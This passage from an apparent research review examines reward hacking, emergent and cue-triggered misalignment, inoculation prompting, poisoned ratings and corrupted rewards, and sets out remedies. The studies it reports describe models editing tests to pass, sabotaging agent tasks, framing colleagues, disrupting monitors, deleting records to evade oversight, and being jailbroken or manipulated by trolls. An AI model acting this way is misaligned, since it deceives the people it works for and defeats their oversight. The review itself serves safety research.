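Anthropic then applied ordinary safety training, using RLHF on prompts that resembled chats. Dubiński and colleagues report that this reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. The 70% is a share of the earlier misbehaviour, so a model that sabotaged 20% of tasks before the safety training could still sabotage 14% afterwards.

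A model can satisfy both kinds of training by behaving well in chats and badly in agent tasks. The safety training contained only chats, so it put little pressure on the model to change its behaviour elsewhere. The retailer should therefore not take an agent's good behaviour in customer chats as evidence of how it will treat the company's software.

### How far cheating spread in other experiments

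Golechha and colleagues at AISI trained four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the cheats, even though it also told the models not to use them. When the models instead learned about the cheats from about 70,000 fictitious documents, only the two Olmo models learned to cheat.

Other misbehaviour followed unevenly. After training on the documents, the smaller Olmo model chose to frame a colleague in 65% of trials in one run and 39% in another, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% and 3.5% of Betley and colleagues' questions. Cheating may not have caused all of this, since the same model also drifted towards misbehaviour in a control run where cheating was impossible. In two of the other models, training on the documents was enough to raise misalignment, which Anthropic had not found. Golechha and colleagues scored answers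 more strictly, because the original scoring had counted some confused or evasive replies as malicious. Their results support the claim that cheating can lead to general misbehaviour, but not the claim that it usually does.

The researchers suggest that a model can memorise three cheats without becoming generally inclined to cheat. Open models may also associate cheating less strongly with bad character than Claude does, or have a weaker sense of being one particular assistant. The researchers have not yet tested these explanations.

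OpenAI's results suggest a milder kind of spread, in which models became more dishonest but not openly malicious. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks because its grader did not notice edited tests. They also trained GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 examples of cheating. Neither model gave any misaligned answers on the main set of questions. But both more often answered confidently when a question required a tool they did not have, and removed safety checks that stood in the way of a goal. The toxic persona component also became more active in GPT-4o.

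OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) found no misaligned persona in o3 during part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model also gave no misaligned answers on two of the tests Anthropic had used. However, it very rarely cheated successfully in that part of the training, so there was little cheating that could have led to wider misbehaviour. The model did reason more and more about how its work would be graded, which fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that it came to favour the grader. A model can apparently become preoccupied with its score without developing a misaligned persona.

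Some experiments have tested only whether cheating leads to more cheating. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, in which models trained by reinforcement learning on fairly obvious ways of gaming a task also came to use some subtler and more elaborate ones. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024) likewise found that models which had learned to exploit flawed supervision sometimes exploited it in new settings. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that GPT-OSS models carried a tendency to cheat from one coding problem to others much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

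*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* (2025) tested whether training a model on minor cheats leads to serious ones. The researchers generated 8,993 tasks, each of which explained how the reward worked and made clear that the available cheat was unethical and forbidden. In one task, an agent flew a drone through a burnt warehouse and earned a point for every hot spot it photographed. It could create hot spots with a welding torch, then delete the record of the torch's use. After training on cheats that did only minor harm, GPT-4.1 successfully cheated on 78% of tasks where cheating did serious harm, up from 28%. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the cheating rate from 23% to 50% on tasks where cheating required evading oversight.

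This effect is strong but narrower than emergent misalignment. All the tasks had a similar structure and stated how to earn the reward, so GPT-4.1 may have learned to look for loopholes in such descriptions and ignore the harm. Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini, which had no special training, successfully cheated on more than half of the tasks that required both serious harm and evading oversight.

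### Telling the model that it may cheat

The surest way to prevent cheating from spreading is to stop the model from learning to cheat, but developers cannot close every loophole. *Inoculation prompting* accepts some cheating, but the training prompt tells the model that the cheat is permitted, so that cheating no longer implies breaking the rules. After training, developers remove that permission.

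In the earlier example, an honest programmer with permission to edit a test might do so half the time, as the cheat would. Each edited test multiplies the odds of the cheat by 0.5/0.5, or 1, so they stay at 1 to 999 however many examples the model sees. Training on insecure code that students had supposedly requested for a class may have been harmless for the same reason. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that permission breaks a link between cheating and misalignment that the model learned from its original training text. Rogero notes, however, that nobody yet understands well why the method works.

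Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%, and said it had begun using the method to train Claude. Golechha and colleagues got less clear results from the smaller Olmo model. It learned to cheat under all six prompts, and did so fastest when the prompt encouraged cheating. It framed a colleague and disrupted a monitor most often with inoculation prompts. Their KL penalty may have limited misalignment in every version, which would make any benefit from inoculation harder to see.

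Inoculation also leaves the cheating in place, so the retailer would still get refund code that passes its tests but doesn't work. Penalising cheats that a detector catches addresses this more directly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared both approaches on a small Qwen model, in a coding task and in medical conversations where the reward partly favoured sycophancy. Models trained with the best interventions performed as well as models trained where cheating was impossible.

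### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

A treated model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its bad training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry.

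They found the same pattern after several treatments for insecure code. In most of these tests, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text. For the code with a teaching purpose, it was a sentence about preparing a class.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chats | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
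| 20% insecure code, 80% good chats | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code for a stated teaching purpose | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

Training on good chats worked much better after the insecure code than mixed with it, and the remaining 0.41% is small. But these results change how we should read an earlier success, in which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repaired a misaligned GPT-4o with only about 120 examples of secure code. They judged the repair by the model's answers to ordinary questions, which cannot show whether it still misbehaves when a cue is present.

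Inoculation can create new cues for misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. The model later gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts, including one that called it "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The rate was especially high when the prompt told it not to fear offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. That prompt is close to the wording that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in July 2025. The result shows that a careless prompt can bring out the effects of bad training, but it does not explain Grok's behaviour, because GPT-4.1 without the bad training stayed aligned under the same prompt.

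In another test, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When a question used that format, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time. An inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying nearly eliminated this behaviour in most runs. But when the researchers used the same prompt again after training, the rate rose to almost 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in some runs. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked far better, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

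These experiments trained models to imitate fixed examples, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. That difference may favour Anthropic's method. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false trivia answers, repeating the inoculation prompt produced 21.6% misaligned answers if another model had written the examples and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Including the reasoning behind each answer also helped in a similar test on a DeepSeek model. When Anthropic added permission to finished transcripts and trained a model to imitate them, misalignment persisted, especially in agent tasks.

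Dubiński and colleagues still consider the treatments useful, since they often remove misbehaviour under ordinary prompts and reduce it when cues are present. A developer who knows what the bad data looked like can test for the misbehaviour. For example, if a coding agent once edited tests, the developer can give it new tasks where the tests are editable. Without that knowledge, there are too many possible cues to try.

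### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers also use *consistency training*, which rewards a model for giving similar answers across several attempts or several wordings of a question. This saves the cost of human labels, but a model can misbehave consistently. Suppose developers take three attempts at each task and train the model on whatever the majority did. If the model cheats on 30% of attempts, cheating is the majority behaviour only 22% of the time, so training makes it rarer. If the model flatters users on 70% of attempts, flattery is the majority behaviour 78% of the time, so training makes it more common.

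In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency training methods on open models that they had first trained to misbehave. Despite the title, the methods usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment. Methods that train a model on its own selected or revised answers reduced reward hacking in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, but sycophancy in only 25%. A method that matched the model's internal activity across prompts reduced reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 19.

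Africa and Mani suggest that sycophantic replies all follow much the same template, while cheating takes many forms and so is easier to disrupt. Majority voting only partly explains the drop in cheating, because training a model on single, unselected answers of its own also reduced it. This training did not increase sycophancy, which suggests that the rise in sycophancy came from selecting or revising answers.

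The danger depends on the model and on when developers apply the method. Sycophancy rose by about 20 points in a Llama model that had only learned to predict text, but hardly changed in the version already trained as an assistant. In exploratory runs on models with 70 billion parameters, consistency training made reward hacking worse. Africa and Mani ran each of these experiments only once, so the results are a reason to test large models separately but don't establish a general reversal.

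### Whether poisoned ratings and trolls do the same

The closest test of poisoned feedback is OpenAI's experiment with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, because it corrupted the reward rather than the training examples. But that grader favoured bad answers throughout training, whereas honest user ratings would counteract false ones. A few false thumbs-up might therefore never strengthen a bad character enough to noticeably change the model's behaviour.

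A model can learn to misbehave even when only part of its training data is bad. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of good and bad examples, broad misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona component became more active at only 5%. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained on 5% insecure code still misbehaved when the cue was present. On cheating alone, Wang (2026) reports that open models in Countdown-Code, a small test environment, learned to cheat even when only a small fraction of the examples they imitated contained cheating.

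Attackers who supply feedback usually control at most a few per cent of it. If ratings affect a model the way training examples do, poisoning is therefore more likely to cause misbehaviour tied to a particular subject or phrase than to produce an openly malicious chatbot. This is an inference, since none of these mixtures consisted of ratings.

Troll messages are examples to imitate, and much of the text that activated the toxic persona component was toxic speech, so abuse could plausibly strengthen the same character. But the closest evidence shows little misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on bad material written by people, including insecure code, wrong mathematics, and questions and answers that broke OpenAI's content rules. After they excluded versions of the model that had become incoherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. People's mistakes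 and rule-breaking may be too varied to suggest one consistent character, though messages from a coordinated group of trolls could be consistent enough to do so.

The chatbots that Weeks and colleagues trained on abuse behaved somewhat like conditionally misaligned models, since they were mostly abusive to people who had been abusive first. But the researchers counted toxic replies, so we can't tell from their results whether a chatbot would also lie or sabotage a task. Hillel and colleagues came closer to the original experiment when they used 200 false ratings to teach a model to skip a security check in its code. Asking such a model Betley and colleagues' questions, with and without coding cues, would show whether poisoned ratings can cause emergent misalignment.

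## Which failures count as misalignment, and how to tell them apart

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines an AI system as aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. This definition gives a clear answer only when designers and users want the same thing. When a prankster got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar, the chatbot did what its user wanted, against the dealer's wishes.

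Under other definitions, different failures count as misalignment. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines a policy's misalignment as the average size of the gap between proxy and true reward, |r̃ − r\*|, over the situations and actions that the policy leads to. By this measure, even a harmless error counts as misalignment, such as overrating every reply by one point. The Tahoe conversation would show no misalignment if the developers' reward model would have scored the deal as low as it deserved. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call a failure misalignment only when the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent.

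### Sorting failures by design stage, culprit or remedy

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues sort accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that the designers did not intend, by where the design went wrong. Their example is an office-cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own vision, because the objective is wrong. The designers may know that the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones, yet be unable to check every item. A robot with the right objective may still carry habits from the office to a factory, where they are dangerous. Amodei and colleagues treat security as a separate subject, so their list leaves out trolls and poisoned ratings.

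Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sort the faults of RLHF by whether they arise in the feedback, the reward model or the policy. They call a problem tractable if better versions of RLHF could address it, and fundamental if a full solution needs something other than RLHF. In their view, poisoning by individual evaluators is tractable, but the problem of systems misleading honest evaluators is fundamental, because any system trained on approval can gain from undeserved approval. They also call the exploitation of finished policies tractable, but it had not been solved by 2026, when the British shop's chatbot reportedly offered an 80% discount.

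Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, classifies dangerous systems by what made them dangerous and when. The cause can be someone's deliberate act, a mistake, the environment or the system itself, and it can operate before or after deployment, which gives eight pathways. Systems that keep learning after deployment are hard to classify. Yampolskiy lists learning from bad examples among the dangers that arise within a deployed system, but if trolls supply the examples, the cause is also deliberate. He acknowledges that most problems fit several categories.

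*The AI risk repository* (2024) used Yampolskiy's scheme as the starting point for its own causal classification. For example, it classifies a person's use of a language model to write fake news for political gain as a deliberate act after deployment. This identifies who caused the harm, but not whether the model should have refused.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes five failures that need more than one party. Several parties may push a system into conditions where its measure breaks down, or may clash although their goals are compatible. An opponent may also exploit gaps in a system's model of the world, feed it false or selected evidence, or take control of something it relies on. False reviews are false evidence, and a seller who discourages unhappy customers from leaving reviews is selecting the evidence.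 None of this requires malice, and Manheim cites two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book was priced at tens of millions of dollars.

Shah and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, group risks by the remedies they share. In *misuse*, the user is the adversary and instructs the system to cause harm the developer did not intend. In *misalignment*, the AI system is the adversary. A *mistake* is harm the system did not know it would cause. *Structural risks* come from interactions among many people, organisations or systems, with no single one at fault. They stress that these categories overlap and do not cover every risk.

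The table applies the five schemes to this report's three failures, which not all of these works discuss by name.

| Scheme | Wrong measure | Manipulated or poisoned ratings | Hostile users of a finished system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Accident, from a wrong objective | Accident if the system misleads its raters, outside the scheme if people attack it | Outside the scheme |
| Yampolskiy | Mistake before deployment | Deliberate act before deployment, if people supply bad data | Deliberate act after deployment |
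| Manheim | Outside the five, since one party is enough | False or selected evidence | Exploiting gaps in the system's model |
| Casper and colleagues | Mostly the reward model | Feedback | Policy |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment if the system knows it is causing harm, otherwise a mistake | No single area | Misuse |

The schemes agree most about reward misspecification, which everyone except Manheim treats as a design fault in the system, and least about adversarial users.

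### Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward

A system can also go wrong when its reward is correct. Suppose the customers who quoted an order number in the retailer's training conversations were exactly the ones owed a refund. The assistant, correctly rewarded for paying genuine claims, may learn to pay those claims, or it may learn to pay anyone who quotes an order number. Both policies earn the same reward in training, and the difference shows only when a customer with a real order number asks for a refund on an undamaged kettle.

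This is *goal misgeneralisation*. Casper and colleagues count it as a fundamental problem because conditions after release can always differ from those in training. In one of their examples, a system trained by RLHF comes to pursue the process by which people give the reward instead of the intended goal. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists goal misgeneralisation and reward misspecification as separate reasons a system may have an incentive to deceive.

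The distinction affects how to fix the failure. The retailer's assistant needs training conversations in which a customer quotes a real order number but is owed nothing. Changing the reward would not help, because the reward was never wrong.

### Whether falling for a troll is misalignment

One side of the dispute holds that a troll's success is misuse or a security fault, because a hostile person chose the outcome. On this view, the success doesn't show that the system had the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues accordingly list resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safety training with prompts, among their defences against misuse. Most of the other defences on that list, such as monitoring and restricting access to vetted users, would not change the system's goals.

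Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument gives this view some support. They focus mainly on future systems that surpass people at nearly all intellectual work, and point out that someone can carry out a harmful plan with such a system only if it reliably does what that person wants. On their account, misuse therefore requires a good deal of alignment, at least with the user. They add that this tension between alignment and preventing misuse may also exist in current systems, with less at stake.

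The opposing view starts from what the dealer wanted, which was a chatbot that sells cars on acceptable terms to honest and dishonest customers alike, not one that agrees with whoever is typing. On this view, if a chatbot gives up that purpose because somebody asks it to, it never had that purpose. It had learned something that only looked the same with polite customers, like the assistant that pays anyone with an order number.

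This is persuasive when a troll only asks or insists. An assistant that refuses four requests for a discount and grants the fifth has learned nothing new about the customer, the kettle or the shop's rules. A forged document is different, because even an employee who is loyal and has sound aims may act on a forged letter from head office if they believe it is real.

It is often unclear whether a message changed a language model's beliefs or its aims, since both depend on the text it reads. An investigator can try to find out by continuing the conversation and proving to the agent that the document was forged. If it goes back to charging for snacks, it was probably deceived. If it keeps giving them away, deception alone does not explain its behavior. The test is imperfect, because an agent that simply follows the latest message would also go back to charging.

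Not every successful exploit is proof of a wrong goal. Casper and colleagues note that even superhuman policies can fail catastrophically against opponents built to exploit them, and that this can happen after training with a perfect reward. If a program trained only to win a game loses to a strange strategy it never met in training, the loss is a poor reason to conclude that it had a goal other than winning.

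Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly enough to include cases in which training has given a model an "instinctive" bias. Anthropic suspects that its training made the shopkeeper Claudius too willing to grant requests. If so, an employee who exploited that willingness may have been misusing a system that was also misaligned. The employee's part can fairly be called misuse, but the developer is still responsible for changing the training.

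### Whether an exploit reveals a wrong reward

*Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* proposes that hostile users can jailbreak language models because the reward used in training failed to capture the intended behaviour. The paper introduces a measure of this failure and uses it to search automatically for prompts that defeat a model's safety training. Prompts found on open models often also worked on closed ones such as GPT-4o.

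If the claim is right, the third failure is largely a case of the first, and better rewards should prevent both. But the paper infers the reward from the trained model's own behaviour, without examining the reward that developers used. The odds formula for RLHF shows why this matters. Anyone who knows the odds between two replies before and after training can run it backwards:

implied score difference = β · log(odds after / odds before).

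Suppose a certain trick gets the starting model to grant a forbidden discount 10% of the time and the trained model to grant it 50% of the time. The odds of granting it have risen from 1/9 to 1, a factor of 9. With β at 0.1, the implied reward is 0.1 × log 9, or about 0.22 points, higher for granting the discount than for refusing, so by this calculation the reward was misspecified.

But the real reward model might score the discount 0.3 points lower than a refusal. If no such trick appeared in training, the assistant never received that score, and it may have become more compliant because compliance earned high rewards in other situations. The implied reward would then describe what the assistant learned rather than what its developers rewarded.

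An exploit can also succeed when even the implied reward is right. If the starting model grants the discount 90% of the time and the trained model grants it 60% of the time, training has made refusal more likely. The implied reward is about 0.18 points higher for refusing the discount than for granting it, but the trick still works more often than not.

Developers can check which explanation applies by using the reward model from training to score the harmful reply and a refusal in the exploited conversation. If the harmful reply scores higher, the reward is wrong and needs correcting. If the refusal scores higher, the policy failed to learn or generalise what the reward already encoded, and more varied training is a better remedy. The paper's successful attacks show that the measure is good at finding weaknesses, but not which of the two causes produced them. Casper and colleagues' point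 about perfect rewards suggests that a wrong reward cannot explain them all.

### One formula for a corrupted reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a wide range of failures with a single model. In this report's notation, it is

r̃(s) = C_s(r\*(s)),

where s is the agent's situation, r\* is the true reward and r̃ is the reward the agent observes. The corruption function C_s turns one into the other and can differ between situations. In most situations it changes nothing. One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. There, C_s turns every true reward into 1, the maximum.

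For the boat in *CoastRunners*, C_s raises the reward for circling in the lagoon, whose true value is zero. When the retailer's assistant falsely promises a refund, C_s gives a harmful reply a thumbs-up, and when resellers approve every waived deadline, it records a loss as a success. A hostile message to a finished agent also fits if the agent takes it as evidence of what its owner wants, as when the forged board minutes made free snacks look like company policy.

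The formula therefore covers some cases of each of the three failures, but not all. For example, a troll can exploit a wrongly generalised goal without corrupting any reward. The formula also doesn't distinguish an honest design error from a deliberate attack, so it can't show who was responsible.

Everitt and colleagues use the model to prove that an agent can't recover the true reward if any corruption is possible. Suppose customers' ratings are worth 0.2 on average for an honest report of a failed refund and 0.8 for a false promise. These ratings may be correct, or they may be exactly inverted, so that the honest report is worth 0.8 and the false promise 0.2. The assistant sees the same ratings either way and so has to behave the same way. If it makes the false promise with probability p, its true reward is

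- 0.2 + 0.6p if the ratings are correct
- 0.8 − 0.6p if they are inverted.

The two add up to 1 for every p, so in at least one case the assistant earns 0.5 or less, while the best reply would have earned 0.8. Its loss in the worse case is at least 0.3, half the largest possible loss of 0.6. Everitt and colleagues prove in general that no policy's worst-case loss can be less than half that of the worst policy.

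They call this unsurprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. More discouragingly, they construct environments in which only a few situations are corrupt, good options are plentiful and the agent can go wherever it likes, yet an agent that tries to infer the true reward can still do as badly as one that simply maximises the observed reward. With 100 situations in which the reward might be corrupt, either agent can lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 at every step, because it settles in the situation that looks best and observes nothing that contradicts that impression.

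### Why independent sources of reward help

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a situation only by being in it, so the robot can learn the reward of being in the shower only while it is there. Everitt and colleagues show that the problem can be solved if the agent can also learn about a situation from elsewhere, for example from a person who evaluates it carefully later.

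One source is enough if the agent knows it is sound. Otherwise, if at most q sources are corrupt, the agent needs more than 2q sources in total, because the sound ones then form a majority and agree with one another. The retailer could check a promised refund against the customer's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the payment system's record and a follow-up message a month later. If at most one is wrong, the majority is right. With only two sources, the retailer would notice a disagreement but not know which to believe.

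The proof assumes that the number of corrupt sources is limited. Everitt and colleagues consider this assumption natural for faulty sensors, but less so for people who make systematic errors. If the assistant falsely tells 1,000 customers that their refunds are on the way and they all give it a thumbs-up, every rating depends on the same false message, and a majority vote would confirm it.

Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, also argue for using different kinds of checks. They warn that a system trained and tested with similar methods may be "doomed to success". OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o, which counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had this weakness. Reis and La Cava recommend combining tests of behaviour with methods that examine a model's internal activity. They argue mostly by analogy with immune systems and computer security, but also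 cite a study in which medical language models trained on web data corrupted by misinformation matched uncorrupted models on standard benchmarks.

### Three questions for an investigator

Someone investigating a particular failure can learn a lot from three questions.

To check whether a failure would have happened with honest users, an investigator can repeat the conversation without the hostile messages, keeping the system prompt and everything else the same. This is easy, but detecting rare behaviour takes many trials. If an assistant makes a false promise in 1% of honest conversations, there is a 37% chance that none will appear in 100 test conversations, and a 5% chance that none will appear in 300.

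*Would the behaviour have happened with correct ratings?* A correct rating is the answer an honest, fully informed rater would give to the question the developers asked. If the behaviour would still have earned a high reward, the developers asked the wrong question or measured the wrong thing. Retraining a model on corrected ratings is expensive, so developers may have to retrain a smaller copy or rescore a sample of conversations instead.

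The investigator can check whether the suspected training introduced the fault by giving the same input and system prompt to the version of the model from before that training. If the earlier version misbehaves too, the fault was already there.

The table gives the most likely answers for some of the cases in this report.

| Case | With honest users? | With correct ratings? | Without further training? | Likely cause |
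|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat circling in the lagoon | Yes | Yes, the game counted its points correctly | No | Wrong measure |
| ChatGPT's goblins | Yes | No | No | Error in the reward's scores |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Yes | Unclear, since users may really have liked it | No | Changed mix of rewards, including users' approval |
| Simulated booking agent that hid errors | Yes | No | No | Raters who could not see the error |
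| Model taught that an invented animal is real | No | No | No | Poisoned ratings |
| Tay's dictated tweets | No | Yes | Yes | Hostile users and an unguarded command |
| One-dollar Tahoe | No | Probably | Yes | Hostile user of a finished system |
| Grok in July 2025 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Faulty instructions, made worse by trolls |
| Grok in May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unauthorised change to the prompt |
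| Air Canada's bereavement fare | Yes | Probably | Probably | Mistake by the chatbot or in its information |

If all three answers are "yes", the cause is probably not one of the three failures in this report. The investigator should then look at the system prompt, the documents the system reads and its ordinary errors. The last column is less certain for companies that have published little. Nobody outside Microsoft can fill in a row for the offensive tweets that Tay itself composed.

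The questions work best when a failure has one cause, but some failures need two. Grok's worst replies in July may have needed both the obsolete instructions and the hateful posts, in which case removing either would have prevented them.

In other failures, either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose the retailer rewards fast closure, which favours waiving the return deadline over arguing about it, and resellers also rate every waiver favourably. Correcting only the resellers' ratings would not stop the waivers, and neither would removing only the reward for speed. An investigator who tested one change at a time might wrongly rule out both causes. Testing the two changes together would reveal their role.

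The second question can also be a dispute about values, which testing cannot settle. For example, whether a user's approval of flattery was a correct rating depends on whether developers should give people what they enjoy or what is good for them.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

A remedy that works well against one cause may do nothing about another.

| Cause | Remedies that fit | Remedies that miss |
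|---|---|---|
| Wrong measure | Change the measure, limit how far training pushes it | More ratings of the same kind, banning trolls |
| Errors in a reward model | New comparisons of the latest replies, reward models that make different errors | Screening users for malice |
| Raters who lack information | Show them the full record, check outcomes later | More raters with the same limited view |
| Poisoned ratings | Limit each account's influence, separate annotators' tasks, use the company's own records | A reward model that fits the ratings more closely |
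| Wrongly generalised goal | More varied training, tests in unfamiliar situations | Correcting a reward that was already right |
| Hostile users of a finished system | Fixed limits on actions, human approval, tests by people who try to break it | Cleaning the ratings |
| Faulty or altered prompt | Review of changes, repeated tests after each update | Making the model more obedient to its prompt |

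Some remedies work only if nobody is trying to defeat them. One is to make an agent choose at random among many high-scoring plans instead of always taking the top one. Everitt and colleagues find that this can limit the damage from corrupt rewards if good plans greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Suppose an agent picks from its 100 best-scoring plans, and two of them score well only because of an error. It chooses a bad plan 2% of the time, whereas an agent that always took the top plan might choose one every time. But Manheim warns that such methods do not protect against an opponent. In this example, someone who can plant another 98 worthless plans with equally high scores will fill the list with bad plans.

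*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* proposes weakening training wherever the reward is likely to be wrong. This could help with a reward model's accidental errors, if the system can locate them. If the system looks for errors by measuring how much the ratings disagree, the method would not protect against 300 false ratings of an obscure kettle, because those ratings all agree.

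A remedy for one failure can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make systems easier to misuse, because a system that follows people's wishes more reliably also follows malicious ones. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, and call for robustness, outside controls on AI systems and, especially, good governance. At the retailer, training the assistant to understand and satisfy customers would reduce unhelpful replies, but might make it grant more dishonest claims.

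Limits on what a system can do are useful even before anyone knows the cause of a failure. Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring and access restrictions against both misuse and misalignment, and for mistakes they suggest "shields" that check whether an action is safe. A cap on refunds stops an overpayment whether it comes from a bad reward, a ring of resellers or a persuasive customer. The retailer could lower the cap as soon as it notices strange refunds, then investigate. It should also keep the conversations, the ratings, the system prompt and the earlier versions of the model, since it can't answer the three questions without them.
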